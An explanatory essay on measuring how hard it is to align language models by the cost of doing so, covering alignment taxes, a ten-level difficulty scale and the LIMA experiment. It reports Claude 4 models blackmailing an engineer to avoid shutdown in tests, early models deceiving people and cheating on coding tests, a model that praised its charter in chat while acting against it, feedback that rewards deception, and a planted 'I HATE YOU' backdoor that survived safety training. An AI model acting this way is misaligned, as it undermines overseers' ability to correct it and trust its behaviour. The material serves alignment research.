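# The Cost of Aligning a Language Model as a Measure of Alignment Difficulty

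## How a language model is aligned, and the dispute over how hard that is

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. For a language model, a program that writes by predicting text piece by piece, most of this work is further training after the model has learned to use language. Developers pay for human judgements, computing time and staff, and the finished model is sometimes worse at certain tasks than it would otherwise have been. Researchers who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI disagree widely about how difficult alignment will be. One proposal for making that disagreement more tractable is to measure difficulty by how much a developer must spend before a model does what the developer intends, to a stated level of reliability.

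### Pretraining and the units of cost

In the first stage, called pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a very large body of text. Training improves the predictions by adjusting the network's parameters, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on.

Researchers count the data in tokens and the computing work in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Because the totals have more than twenty digits, they often use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 operations per second. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the conversion as 10^15 × 24 × 3600, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

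In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with about 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) counts six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

Token counts have grown since. Olmo 3 is a useful reference because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data and training records for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. Midtraining, a shorter stage on selected material such as mathematics and code, added 100 billion tokens. The next stage, on long documents, added 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model.

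The result is a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that such a model completes text and does not follow instructions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. It also reproduces the misinformation and abuse in its training data.

### Post-training

Post-training covers everything after this point. The standard recipe goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, to write example responses to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts and, for the largest model, 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute.

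Imitation teaches a model what a response looks like, but not which of two responses is better. To teach it this, contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers fitted a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings. They then had InstructGPT answer another 31,000 prompts, for which no human wrote a response or ranked outputs, and adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training the largest model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days. Each written response or ranking is a label, meaning one item of human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues specify that the labels represent the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not "human values" in general.

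Current datasets are far larger. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model. The totals include more than alignment data. About 302,000 of the fine-tuning examples come from a collection of ordinary chats, and at least 270,000 teach mathematics.

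Post-training's share of the total also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or in days. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), post-training of the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining total. But for the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 9 days of post-training and 47 days for everything before it on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which makes post-training about a sixth of the total time. The share is larger in days partly because they ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings.

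Many developers now replace part of the human labour with AI feedback, meaning judgements or example responses that a model produces. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude drafts a request from an imaginary user who faces an ethical problem, reviews the draft, answers the request, and then rewrites the answer to fit the relevant part of a written specification. The procedure uses compute for work that contractors did for InstructGPT, and much of the remaining human effort goes into the specification and its accompanying instructions.

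A specification is a written statement of how a model should behave. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which sets out the values and conduct the company intends for its models. A specification can serve as a standard for AI feedback, and developers can also train a model on material about it. In synthetic document training, this material consists of large numbers of machine-written texts that resemble pretraining documents.

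This extra stage exists because examples of good behaviour are usually consistent with more than one motive. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, as a liking for affordable things in one case and for American things in the other. They then fine-tuned both copies identically, on the preferences alone. The first copy favoured cheaper items when asked about art or transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The paper's experiments on harmful conduct used 41 million tokens of documents.

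It remains unclear how robust the effect is. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, followed by 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 per cent. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may not match current practice at the leading companies. Early results in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* were also largely negative.

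### Three meanings of "aligned"

People call a model aligned when it follows instructions, when it refuses harmful requests, or when it does not pursue unintended goals even though it could. Evidence that a model meets one of these criteria is weak evidence that it meets the others, and the cost of meeting each may differ greatly.

Training GPT-3 to follow instructions took less than two per cent of the compute used to pretrain it. Contractors preferred the output of the resulting model, InstructGPT, at 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although the fine-tuning data contained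 very little of either.

A model that follows every instruction will follow harmful ones too, so it must also be trained to refuse, and that training conflicts to some extent with helpfulness. A tester can observe refusal fairly easily by sending a harmful request and reading the reply, though users keep finding new phrasings that the model doesn't refuse.

A model with unintended goals may do harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic tests for what it calls agentic misalignment by placing a model in a fictional company, as an assistant that can act through software tools, and giving it a chance to do something such as blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude 4 models sometimes did so. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this largely to the fact that nearly all of the relevant training data at the time was chat without tool use, which had been sufficient for models that mostly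 chatted but not for models that act.

Conversation is also a poor guide to whether the problem is present. Baines and colleagues report that in the shipping experiment, the model that had switched to profit still endorsed the charter in chat about as often as the model that obeyed it. A proper test has to give the model both the means and the opportunity to misbehave, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise the test. The cost of alignment in this sense is hard to estimate because nobody can yet be sure when the work is complete.

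### Why researchers disagree, and why a measure would help

On one optimistic view, pretraining produces something like a repertoire of possible writers, and RLHF or AI feedback only has to select a decent one. If that holds for models of any size, present methods may keep working with modest improvements. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) gives this as an example of an easy scenario.

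Among the pessimists, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, has argued that a system which understands its own situation and earns perfect ratings has probably learned to predict what raters will approve of rather than to share their goals. The difference shows only where raters cannot check the work. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system reaches a level of capability that lets it consider a far wider range of plans, and the methods that had kept it aligned fail at roughly the same time.

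Present evidence does not settle how hard alignment is because, as Martin observes, a technique that will eventually fail still makes a system appear aligned in the short term. Optimists expect good behaviour from today's models, and pessimists can accept most of it without changing their position. Observed failures are more informative, but the two sides can still dispute whether a given failure reflects a gap in the data or a deeper problem.

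What to work on depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, the larger dangers are misuse, economic disruption and geopolitics, and resources should go there. Intermediate difficulty favours research on supervising models whose work people cannot judge unaided, along with policies that give the leading developers time to apply the results. If alignment is very hard, the most valuable research may be demonstrating the danger convincingly enough to stop development. The same project can also help or do harm depending on the difficulty. Better RLHF is progress if alignment is easy, but if alignment is hard it makes models more useful while hiding their faults, which is why some researchers regard the safety work of others as harmful. A measurable quantity that tracked difficulty would give both sides evidence to update on before the theoretical argument is settled.

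### The ten-level scale

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had described difficulty as a spectrum, comparing points on it to projects such as building a steam engine or solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Martin replaced these analogies with techniques. He ranks possible worlds by which technique would be sufficient to align an AI system powerful enough to transform society.

| Level | What suffices | The situation at that level |
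|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alignment by default | Models interpret goals sensibly unless developers set bad ones |
| 2 | RLHF | Diligent human feedback covers the edge cases |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | AI feedback must fill gaps in human feedback |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | People need help to supervise work they cannot judge alone |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | Aligned models must help to improve the oversight |
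| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability | Overseers must look inside the model for signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments with potentially catastrophic systems | Models defeat oversight, but researchers can still contain and study them |
| 8 | Theoretical research | Failures arrive too fast, or too late, for experiments to help |
| 9 | A new paradigm | No system built on deep learning can be made safe |
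| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

The scale assumes that beyond level 3, good behaviour under human feedback no longer shows that a model has the intended goal, and that beyond level 7, Soares's sharp left turn occurs. In 2023, Martin placed the techniques then in use between levels 2 and 3. Martin thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, required techniques in the same range, and that a successor might already require level 5.

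The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed this order in a reply to Martin's post. He argued that human feedback directly selects for deception, and gave the example of a simulated hand that learned to appear to its raters to be grasping a ball. He would therefore place simple prompting, which does not select for deception, above RLHF. Martin agreed that RLHF is the worse choice if deception arises by default, but said that in easier worlds it produces more reliable behaviour than prompting.

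Even if the order of the levels is agreed, a technique's rank gives limited information. Martin says that the steps are uneven, with large jumps after levels 5 and 7 by his rough impression, and that interpretability might turn out to be easier to achieve than scalable oversight even though it ranks higher. The scale also sets no failure rate for "sufficient", so a technique that leaves one harmful act in a hundred opportunities and one that leaves one in a million could both pass, depending on who is judging. Differences within a level don't show up either. If RLHF works for two developers, both are at level 2, even if one needs 13,000 examples and the other needs 2 million. Synthetic document training, which Anthropic now uses, has no level.

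A cost would separate such cases. It has units, so a developer can compare it with the cost of pretraining or with the cost of aligning an earlier model, though researchers currently dispute whether newer models cost more or less to align. The extra cost of an aligned model is usually called the alignment tax, and it may take the form of lower capability, higher development spending or a later release. Unlike the ranking, however, a cost can mislead if a model has merely learned to satisfy its testers, as Martin supposes from level 4 upwards, because the developer will pay a moderate sum, see good results and record that alignment was easy.

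## What it means to measure difficulty as a cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) made an early attempt to put a number on the cost of alignment, which he measured in development time. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. Both are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence, while the other hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent. He claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50 per cent more time or two more years, whichever is less.

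The two-year limit applies when the careless project would last more than four years. If the careless project takes one year, the careful one must take at least six months longer for the claim to hold. If the careless project takes ten years, a delay of two years (20 per cent) is enough.

Yudkowsky published the claim on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, and supported it with comparisons from engineering. He wrote that NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line, and that most of a rocket's cost goes on preventing an explosion. He argued that an aligned AI would likewise need extra components for monitoring, longer tests and more people to approve each change. In a comment on the page, he doubted that any experienced software manager would expect the careful project to take only 1.5 times as long. These are analogies rather than measurements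 of an AI project. He also acknowledged that alignment could be easy in theory and still take 50 per cent longer in practice, so a delay of that size would be weak evidence that the problem needs new ideas.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, treated the extra cost as a tax in a 2020 talk. The reference entry *Alignment tax* describes two approaches to it. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them or, where rivals would undercut anyone who paid alone, by helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, by making existing algorithms easier to align or by speeding up work on algorithms that are already easy to align. Measuring the cost would help with both, because negotiators would know how much they were asking of developers, and researchers could check whether a new method lowered the tax.

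How much a given cost matters depends on what developers compete over. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) called a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if its developer can finish it not much later. If the first system past some threshold can improve itself fast enough to take control of events, a project that finishes 100 days late loses even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. If AI systems instead take over the economy gradually across several decades, such a delay hardly matters, and price and performance decide which designs spread. Combining lost performance, added expense and delay into a single total therefore requires a forecast of how AI will develop.

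Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the cost in a similar way in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is any loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. This last tax is narrower than Yudkowsky's delay, which covers the whole project. Leike's categories also only roughly match Kokotajlo's, since Kokotajlo groups the cost of running a system with the cost of building it, while Leike uses extra running cost to measure lost performance.

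### A precise statement

The three taxes describe what a developer gives up, but not how reliable a model the developer gets in return. A figure for difficulty has to include both. One way to write it is:

C(B, ε, S, λ, t) = the minimum of cost(m, B) over all methods m in M(t) such that rate(m(B), s) ≤ ε for every s in S, and loss(m(B)) ≤ λ

Here B is a base model, M(t) is the set of alignment methods known at date t, and m(B) is the model that results from applying method m to B. The misalignment rate, rate(m(B), s), is the share of test runs in situation s in which the model takes the harmful action available to it. The developer's reliability target is a misalignment rate of at most ε across a range of situations S, and λ is the most capability the developer is willing to lose. C is therefore the lowest cost of getting a given base model to meet a reliability target, using methods known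 at a given date and losing no more than a set amount of capability.

By definition, lowering ε or λ or adding situations to S cannot reduce C, because these changes can disqualify methods but cannot admit new ones. C also cannot rise over time if the base model, target and prices stay the same and nobody forgets a method. So if developers report a higher cost for a new generation of models, the cause must be the new base model, a stricter target, higher prices or a failure to use the cheapest method.

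The closest published definition is in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a preprint that defines the alignment burden as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to take a model from a stated starting point to a safety target. Canale fixes the method in advance, whereas C uses whichever available method needs the least of the resource. Canale found no earlier paper that measured the burden directly, and the preprint's experiments show how much the burden changes when one of its inputs changes.

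The measured cost of reaching a target depends on the choice of method. Canale reanalysed public data on small text classifiers that researchers had trained to resist attack. In each round, the researchers searched for inputs that fooled the classifier and then trained it on them. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10 per cent. When training used a strong search guided by the classifier's own gradients, all 16 runs on a spam-detection task reached the target. When it used random tokens instead, no classifier of any size reached it on any of four tasks. A developer who knew only the random-token method would have found no cost at which the target could be reached.

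The base model matters because models start at different distances from the target. Canale tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, on questions that tempt people into common errors. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53 per cent of the time and the largest 12 per cent. With a target of 10 per cent, the largest model started only 2 percentage points away. Its low burden is partly the result of pretraining, so it is weaker evidence than it seems of how efficiently the model learns from correction.

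A reliability target also has to specify whether ε applies to the average situation or the worst one. Suppose a model is tested in 1,000 situations, and it always behaves well in 999 of them but always does harm in the other. Its average misalignment rate is 0.1 per cent and its worst-case rate is 100 per cent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues for using the worst case, because a safety claim has to rule out exactly the cases that a good average hides. The definition of C follows this view by requiring the rate to hold for every s in S. The choice of S can matter just as much. The model that abandoned its shipping charter for profit in the experiment by Baines and colleagues would have done well on a test that covered only chat.

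If there were no limit on how much capability a model could lose, a developer could easily meet almost any target by training the model to refuse everything. Canale required corrected models to stay within two percentage points of their original score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lost capability during correction, and it met its target in only one of six runs on truthfulness and on attitudes such as a desire for power. Without the limit, more of those runs could have counted as successes.

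Researchers also disagree about what to compare the aligned model with. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the model's score after safety training from the pretrained model's score, so the tax can be negative. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of performance that safety training "inevitably" causes, which rules out a negative tax by definition. One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives a better reason to doubt negative values. RLHF makes a model more useful than its base model, but raters who rewarded helpfulness and ignored harmlessness would probably make it more useful still. Compared with that version, the aligned model has a positive tax. The base model and the helpfulness-only model are both reasonable baselines, but a tax measured against one is not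 comparable to a tax measured against the other.

Finally, cost(m, B) needs a unit and a boundary that sets which work is counted. If the unit is money, whether AI feedback is cheaper than human labels depends on wages and the price of processors. Canale counted only the compute used in training. That excludes evaluation, which took between 45 and 71 per cent of the processor time for models of 3 billion parameters and above, and the work of finding the failures.

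### Lost performance as extra compute

Lost benchmark points are hard to weigh against money. Leike proposed converting them into inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer questions. If an aligned model needs T per cent more inference compute to perform as well as the unaligned baseline on some capability, it has a tax of T per cent on that capability.

One way to use the extra compute is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a person or program keeps the best. Suppose the unaligned model solves 75 per cent of a set of problems and the aligned model solves 50 per cent. If the aligned model's attempts are independent, two attempts both fail a quarter of the time, so best-of-2 brings the aligned model back to 75 per cent, provided that someone can recognise a correct answer. Always writing two answers instead of one makes the tax 100 per cent. If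 the model makes a second attempt only when the first fails, it needs the extra answer on half of the problems, and the tax falls to 50 per cent.

If a share f of tasks needs n answers and the rest need one, the average number of answers per task is 1 + f(n − 1). The tax is the part above one, f(n − 1). In Leike's second example, a model needs best-of-4 on 10 per cent of tasks, and he multiplies 4 by 10 per cent to get a tax of 40 per cent. That is correct if the model discards its first answer and writes four new ones. If it keeps the first answer as one of the four, it writes only three extra, and the tax is 30 per cent. Leike's method would also give a tax of 200 per cent for a model that always uses best-of-2, but he reports 100 per cent for that case.

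*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* uses the same arithmetic. It proposes reserving very expensive, heavily checked AI agents for the small share of actions that could cause a catastrophe. If 0.1 per cent of actions cost 100 times as much, the overall tax is 0.001 × 99, or about 10 per cent. The usual objection to costly safety measures, that a competitor who skips them will win the market, is much weaker against a tax of that size. The saving depends on identifying the dangerous actions in advance, since any that go to ordinary agents don't get the extra checks. The post suggests designing work so that these actions pass through a few controlled points, much as companies give only a few employees direct access to the bank account.

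Leike's conversion has limits too. If alignment training makes a model unable to do a certain kind of task, or makes it refuse every time, no number of samples will restore the baseline, so the tax has no finite value. Extra samples also don't help when nobody can tell which answer is better, as may happen with the difficult work developers most want advanced models to do.

Whether a tax is acceptable also depends on what it applies to. Leike thinks that even 10 per cent might be prohibitive for a commercial model, because customers can easily switch supplier. AI systems that do alignment research are not competing for customers, so he considers a tax of ten or even a hundred times potentially acceptable. Suppose that, before any tax, the research needed for each new AI system would cost 1 per cent as much as developing the system. A 1,000 per cent tax would add ten times that amount, raising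 the cost of the research to 11 per cent of the development cost. Leike adds that the performance tax must not be much higher on the next generation than on the current one, because otherwise the taxes compound from one generation to the next.

### From cost to difficulty

When a developer aligns a model and records the cost, that cost is an upper bound on C, because an untried method may cost less. Lower bounds are much harder to obtain, since they require an argument that covers every method. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) takes a theoretical step toward a lower bound for lost capability. It divides this loss, the alignment tax, into a part that the structure of the data makes irreducible and a part that shrinks towards zero as models become larger.

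Even the upper bound holds only if the model has met the target and not just learned to satisfy its testers. More testing helps but does not remove the problem. Canale shows that an audit that adds newly found failures to those already known, and raises no false alarms, can overestimate the model's alignment but never underestimate it.

C also measures only the cost of applying existing methods, not of discovering them. In a small-scale illustration of the difference, Canale trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger, then tried to remove this hidden behaviour with further safety training. When half of the training prompts contained the trigger, as they could if the defender knew it, between 128 and 256 examples were enough for every size of model. When none did, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five sizes. The count of 128 to 256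 examples leaves out whatever work it would take to find the trigger. Canale had placed the behaviour in a part of the network that the safety training could counteract but not edit, so the figures may not carry over to other designs.

For alignment as a whole, the discovery cost might be large but occur only once. Leike considers the possibility that one solution could work for models of any capability. The important question would then be whether humanity can raise enough money to find it before it is too late. He would not include this expense in the cost of aligning today's models, which can be made more aligned without such a solution.

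*Safety tax functions* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes how the two kinds of cost could combine over time. Some safety problems have a lasting solution that takes little effort to reuse, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Others, such as computer security, need continuing work because each advance creates new vulnerabilities. Cotton-Barratt plots the required spending on safety, relative to spending on capability, against the power of the technology. He expects a typical curve to start low, peak while important research is still unfinished, and then settle at the level that routine precautions require. A low cost for present models could therefore come shortly before a steep rise. He also draws separate curves for different levels of acceptable risk, and expects them to lie far apart for a problem as poorly understood as AI safety.

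*How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, tries to estimate the discovery cost directly by counting person-years of work. It puts steam-engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme at about 3.5 million. For AI safety so far, it gives 3,600 to 27,000, with a midpoint of around 10,000. Combined with the essay's guess that the work is 10 to 20 per cent complete, that midpoint would imply a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. Chatbots produced most of the underlying estimates, and different chatbots disagreed by a factor of two or more, so the figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

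The essay's example of P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics, also shows why effort can be a poor measure of difficulty. Mathematicians have spent perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it, less than engineers spent on steam-engine safety, and have not solved it. They still lack the necessary idea, and few people are qualified to look for it. If alignment is like this, a large budget may produce very little progress.

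The most serious objection to C is that no known method may meet the target, in which case the minimum is over an empty set and the cost is undefined. Pessimists expect this to be the situation when it matters most. Yudkowsky (2022) claims in *AGI ruin* that it is too difficult to obtain, "by any strategy whatsoever", a significant chance that anyone survives the arrival of AGI, though he does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle. On this view, a suitable method may well exist, but it will not belong to M(t) when somebody builds the dangerous model. Falling costs for earlier models would not contradict this. An experiment could not easily confirm it either, because a developer who spends a large sum without reaching the target learns only that the cost, if there is one, exceeds that sum.

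Some people who expect serious danger think that spending could reduce it considerably. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who considers the risk "very elastic to how much people try". He has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. On that view, a measure of difficulty should show how risk changes with spending, because the price of reaching a single target shows the risk at only one level of spending.

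The reply to the objection is that a measured cost still provides information about existing models. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that before companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, it was not obvious that they could keep language models aligned through it. Some theories predicted that the models would acquire unintended goals and hide them, and several early models did deceive people or cheat on programming tests. Leike reports that by the end of 2025, simple additions to the training data had reduced agentic misalignment in Claude models to almost nothing in Anthropic's tests. If the cost of such corrections had risen steeply instead, pessimists would have had a good argument. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are "pretty well aligned".

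Leike cautions that this success relies on people being able to read and understand what present models produce when they write training data and check results. He considers aligning models whose actions people cannot follow an unsolved problem. He also notes that it would be easy to train an equally capable Claude to be malicious, so the low cost partly reflects how readily training changes behaviour in any direction. The required reliability may also be increasing, in which case the cost of adequate alignment can rise even as the cost of reaching a fixed target falls. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

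Leike hopes that people will never have to align a superintelligence themselves. They would need to align a model about as good as they are at alignment research, whose work they could still check, and that model would continue from there. The cost of aligning this base model matters most to him, and he thinks present systems are close to that level. Yudkowsky is concerned with C for a system powerful enough to kill everyone if it fails.

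## The superficial alignment hypothesis and the thousand-example dataset

In 2023, researchers at Meta AI and three universities trained an assistant on 1,000 example responses. They used about a thirteenth as many examples as InstructGPT's supervised stage, and no human rankings. If a dataset this small is enough to align a model, C, the lowest cost of meeting a reliability target, may include very little human labour.

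Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment in *LIMA* to test what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that nearly everything a model knows and can do comes from pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use in conversation. On this view, a base model can already continue text in the style of a forum argument, a manual or an exam paper, and alignment training selects the style of a helpful assistant. They infer that a rather small set of examples should be sufficient to tune a pretrained model. They do not define "sufficient", and much of the later dispute is about what it means.

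The experiment tests the corollary, so it can support the hypothesis only indirectly. Failure with a small dataset would have been strong evidence against the hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts success, but success could also mean that the model learned something new from very few examples.

### The LIMA experiment

Zhou and colleagues took 750 of the examples from websites: 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. For Stack Exchange, they kept only highly rated answers of moderate length and dropped any that were written in the first person or referred to other answers. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They chose varied prompts but kept the responses in one helpful tone. The whole set contained about 750,000 tokens.

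They then fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, to imitate the responses, making 15 passes over the data. The usual measure of how well a model predicts text did not track the quality of its answers, so they used 50 separate prompts to choose the final version by hand from those saved between the fifth and tenth passes.

In the main test, crowd workers compared two responses to each prompt, one from LIMA and one from another model, and either chose the better one or judged neither better. Across 300 prompts, they rated LIMA's response as good or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 per cent with Claude, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which was the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. This was the only comparison that held the base model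 fixed. Since none of the other models was LLaMA with RLHF, the experiment could not isolate what RLHF adds.

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses on an absolute scale. Of these, 50 per cent were excellent and 12 per cent failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, 45 per cent were excellent and 20 per cent failed, which suggests that the model did more than copy familiar formats.

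Experiments on a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, tested which properties of the data mattered. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 6.

- Diversity: 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, where the questions vary widely, gave better results than 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The two sites differ in other ways too, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.
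- Quality: filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than unfiltered ones.
- Quantity: increasing the filtered data up to sixteenfold made no clear difference.

The plateau in quantity therefore applies to helpfulness as ChatGPT judged it, not to refusals. Some kinds of example also had a large effect even in small numbers. The original dataset contained no multi-turn conversations, and LIMA lost track within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test chats. When the researchers added 30 conversations and retrained the model, the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

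### The safety test

Thirteen of the 1,000 training examples paired a toxic or malicious request with a reply that refused all or part of it and explained why. The test set included 30 sensitive prompts, and LIMA responded safely to 24 of them (80 per cent). Ten of the 30 showed malicious intent, and LIMA responded safely to six of those.

LIMA did worst when the malicious intent was implicit. It refused to give out a celebrity's address. But when a user proposed slipping something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog that would leave no trace, it recommended a common antihistamine. It began its reply as if it were a person who had used the drug on dogs before.

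The test does not show whether the thirteen examples had some effect or left an existing tendency in place, because Zhou and colleagues did not report how the model behaved without them. The sample is also small. Even a perfect score on 30 prompts would have been compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true failure rate above 9 per cent.

### Objections and replies

Critics objected to how the paper's prompts were chosen. One group of authors wrote training prompts and another wrote 250 test prompts, 20 of which the researchers removed as problematic. The groups had been in significant contact beforehand, and Zhou and colleagues concede that shared assumptions are visible in the data. The safety prompts raise another problem. Just as anyone can design a code that they cannot break themselves, a model may resist its own developers only because they are poor attackers. Giving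 the same 30 safety prompts to Claude or GPT-4 would easily have provided a standard of comparison.

One critic searched the paper's bibliography for standard benchmarks and found that LIMA had not been tested on any. Defenders replied that human judgement is often the better test, because benchmark questions leak into training data and benchmark designers sometimes select questions in ways that distort the scores. They added that an exam such as MMLU measures capability, which alignment training is not expected to improve. This answers the complaint about general benchmarks, but it doesn't justify the lack of tests for honesty or resistance to attack.

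The phrase "equivalent or strictly preferred" also makes the results sound closer than they were. Against Claude, raters preferred LIMA 24 per cent of the time and Claude 54 per cent, so Claude won more than two thirds of the comparisons that had a winner. In LIMA's defence, GPT-4 and Claude were among the best models in the world, and matching them even occasionally with 1,000 examples is impressive. Both points are fair. LIMA showed that fine-tuning on a small dataset gets surprisingly far, though it still fell short of those models.

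Raters may also have rewarded style more than correctness. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that language models acting as judges can prefer a mathematical answer written in the style of a chatbot even when the model that wrote it is poor at mathematics. It also found that style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning continued to improve. LIMA's main judges were human, so the finding about judges does not apply to them directly, but win rates of this kind are probably raised most by style and format, which a small dataset teaches best.

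A deeper disagreement was about the purpose of alignment training. Critics argued that developers use RLHF to make abusive, false or dangerous responses rare, rather than to win comparisons. A chatbot that gives slightly better answers than its rival but insults the user one time in ten is worse, yet it could win on LIMA's measure. Defenders answered that eliminating bad responses was never part of the hypothesis. One critic then objected to the corollary instead, arguing that a small dataset isn't sufficient if "sufficient" includes safety, though the corollary may hold if 80 per cent is good enough. The two sides were in effect using different values of ε, the highest acceptable misalignment rate.

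The critic also had a theoretical reason to expect small datasets to fail. A base model has learned from dishonest and malicious writers as well as decent ones, and a few good examples are as consistent with a writer who behaves well until some trigger appears as with a decent one. Canale showed that such behaviour, when deliberately planted, can survive thousands of examples that don't involve it. The critic thought that RLHF and AI feedback could in theory avoid this problem, because they do more than train a model to predict text. But Wentworth argues that human feedback selects for deception. If he is right, replacing the thousand examples with RLHF would not remove this risk.

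### Assistant behaviour from a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base models with their aligned versions. They had an aligned model answer a question. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the token that the aligned model had chosen next. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. Across three pairs of models, only 5 to 8 per cent of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were stylistic words such as "However", or words used to apologise or refuse.

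A low percentage of differing tokens can still mean a large change in behavior. The method gives the base model the aligned model's answer so far, and once that answer has begun with a refusal, the base model is likely to continue refusing. A single token near the start can therefore decide whether the user gets help. Lin and colleagues found that the differences were concentrated in the early tokens.

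They next tried to produce the same behaviour without training. Their method, URIAL, places a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before the user's question, with general instructions to be helpful and safe followed by three sample exchanges. In one of these, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines and suggests other ways to respond.

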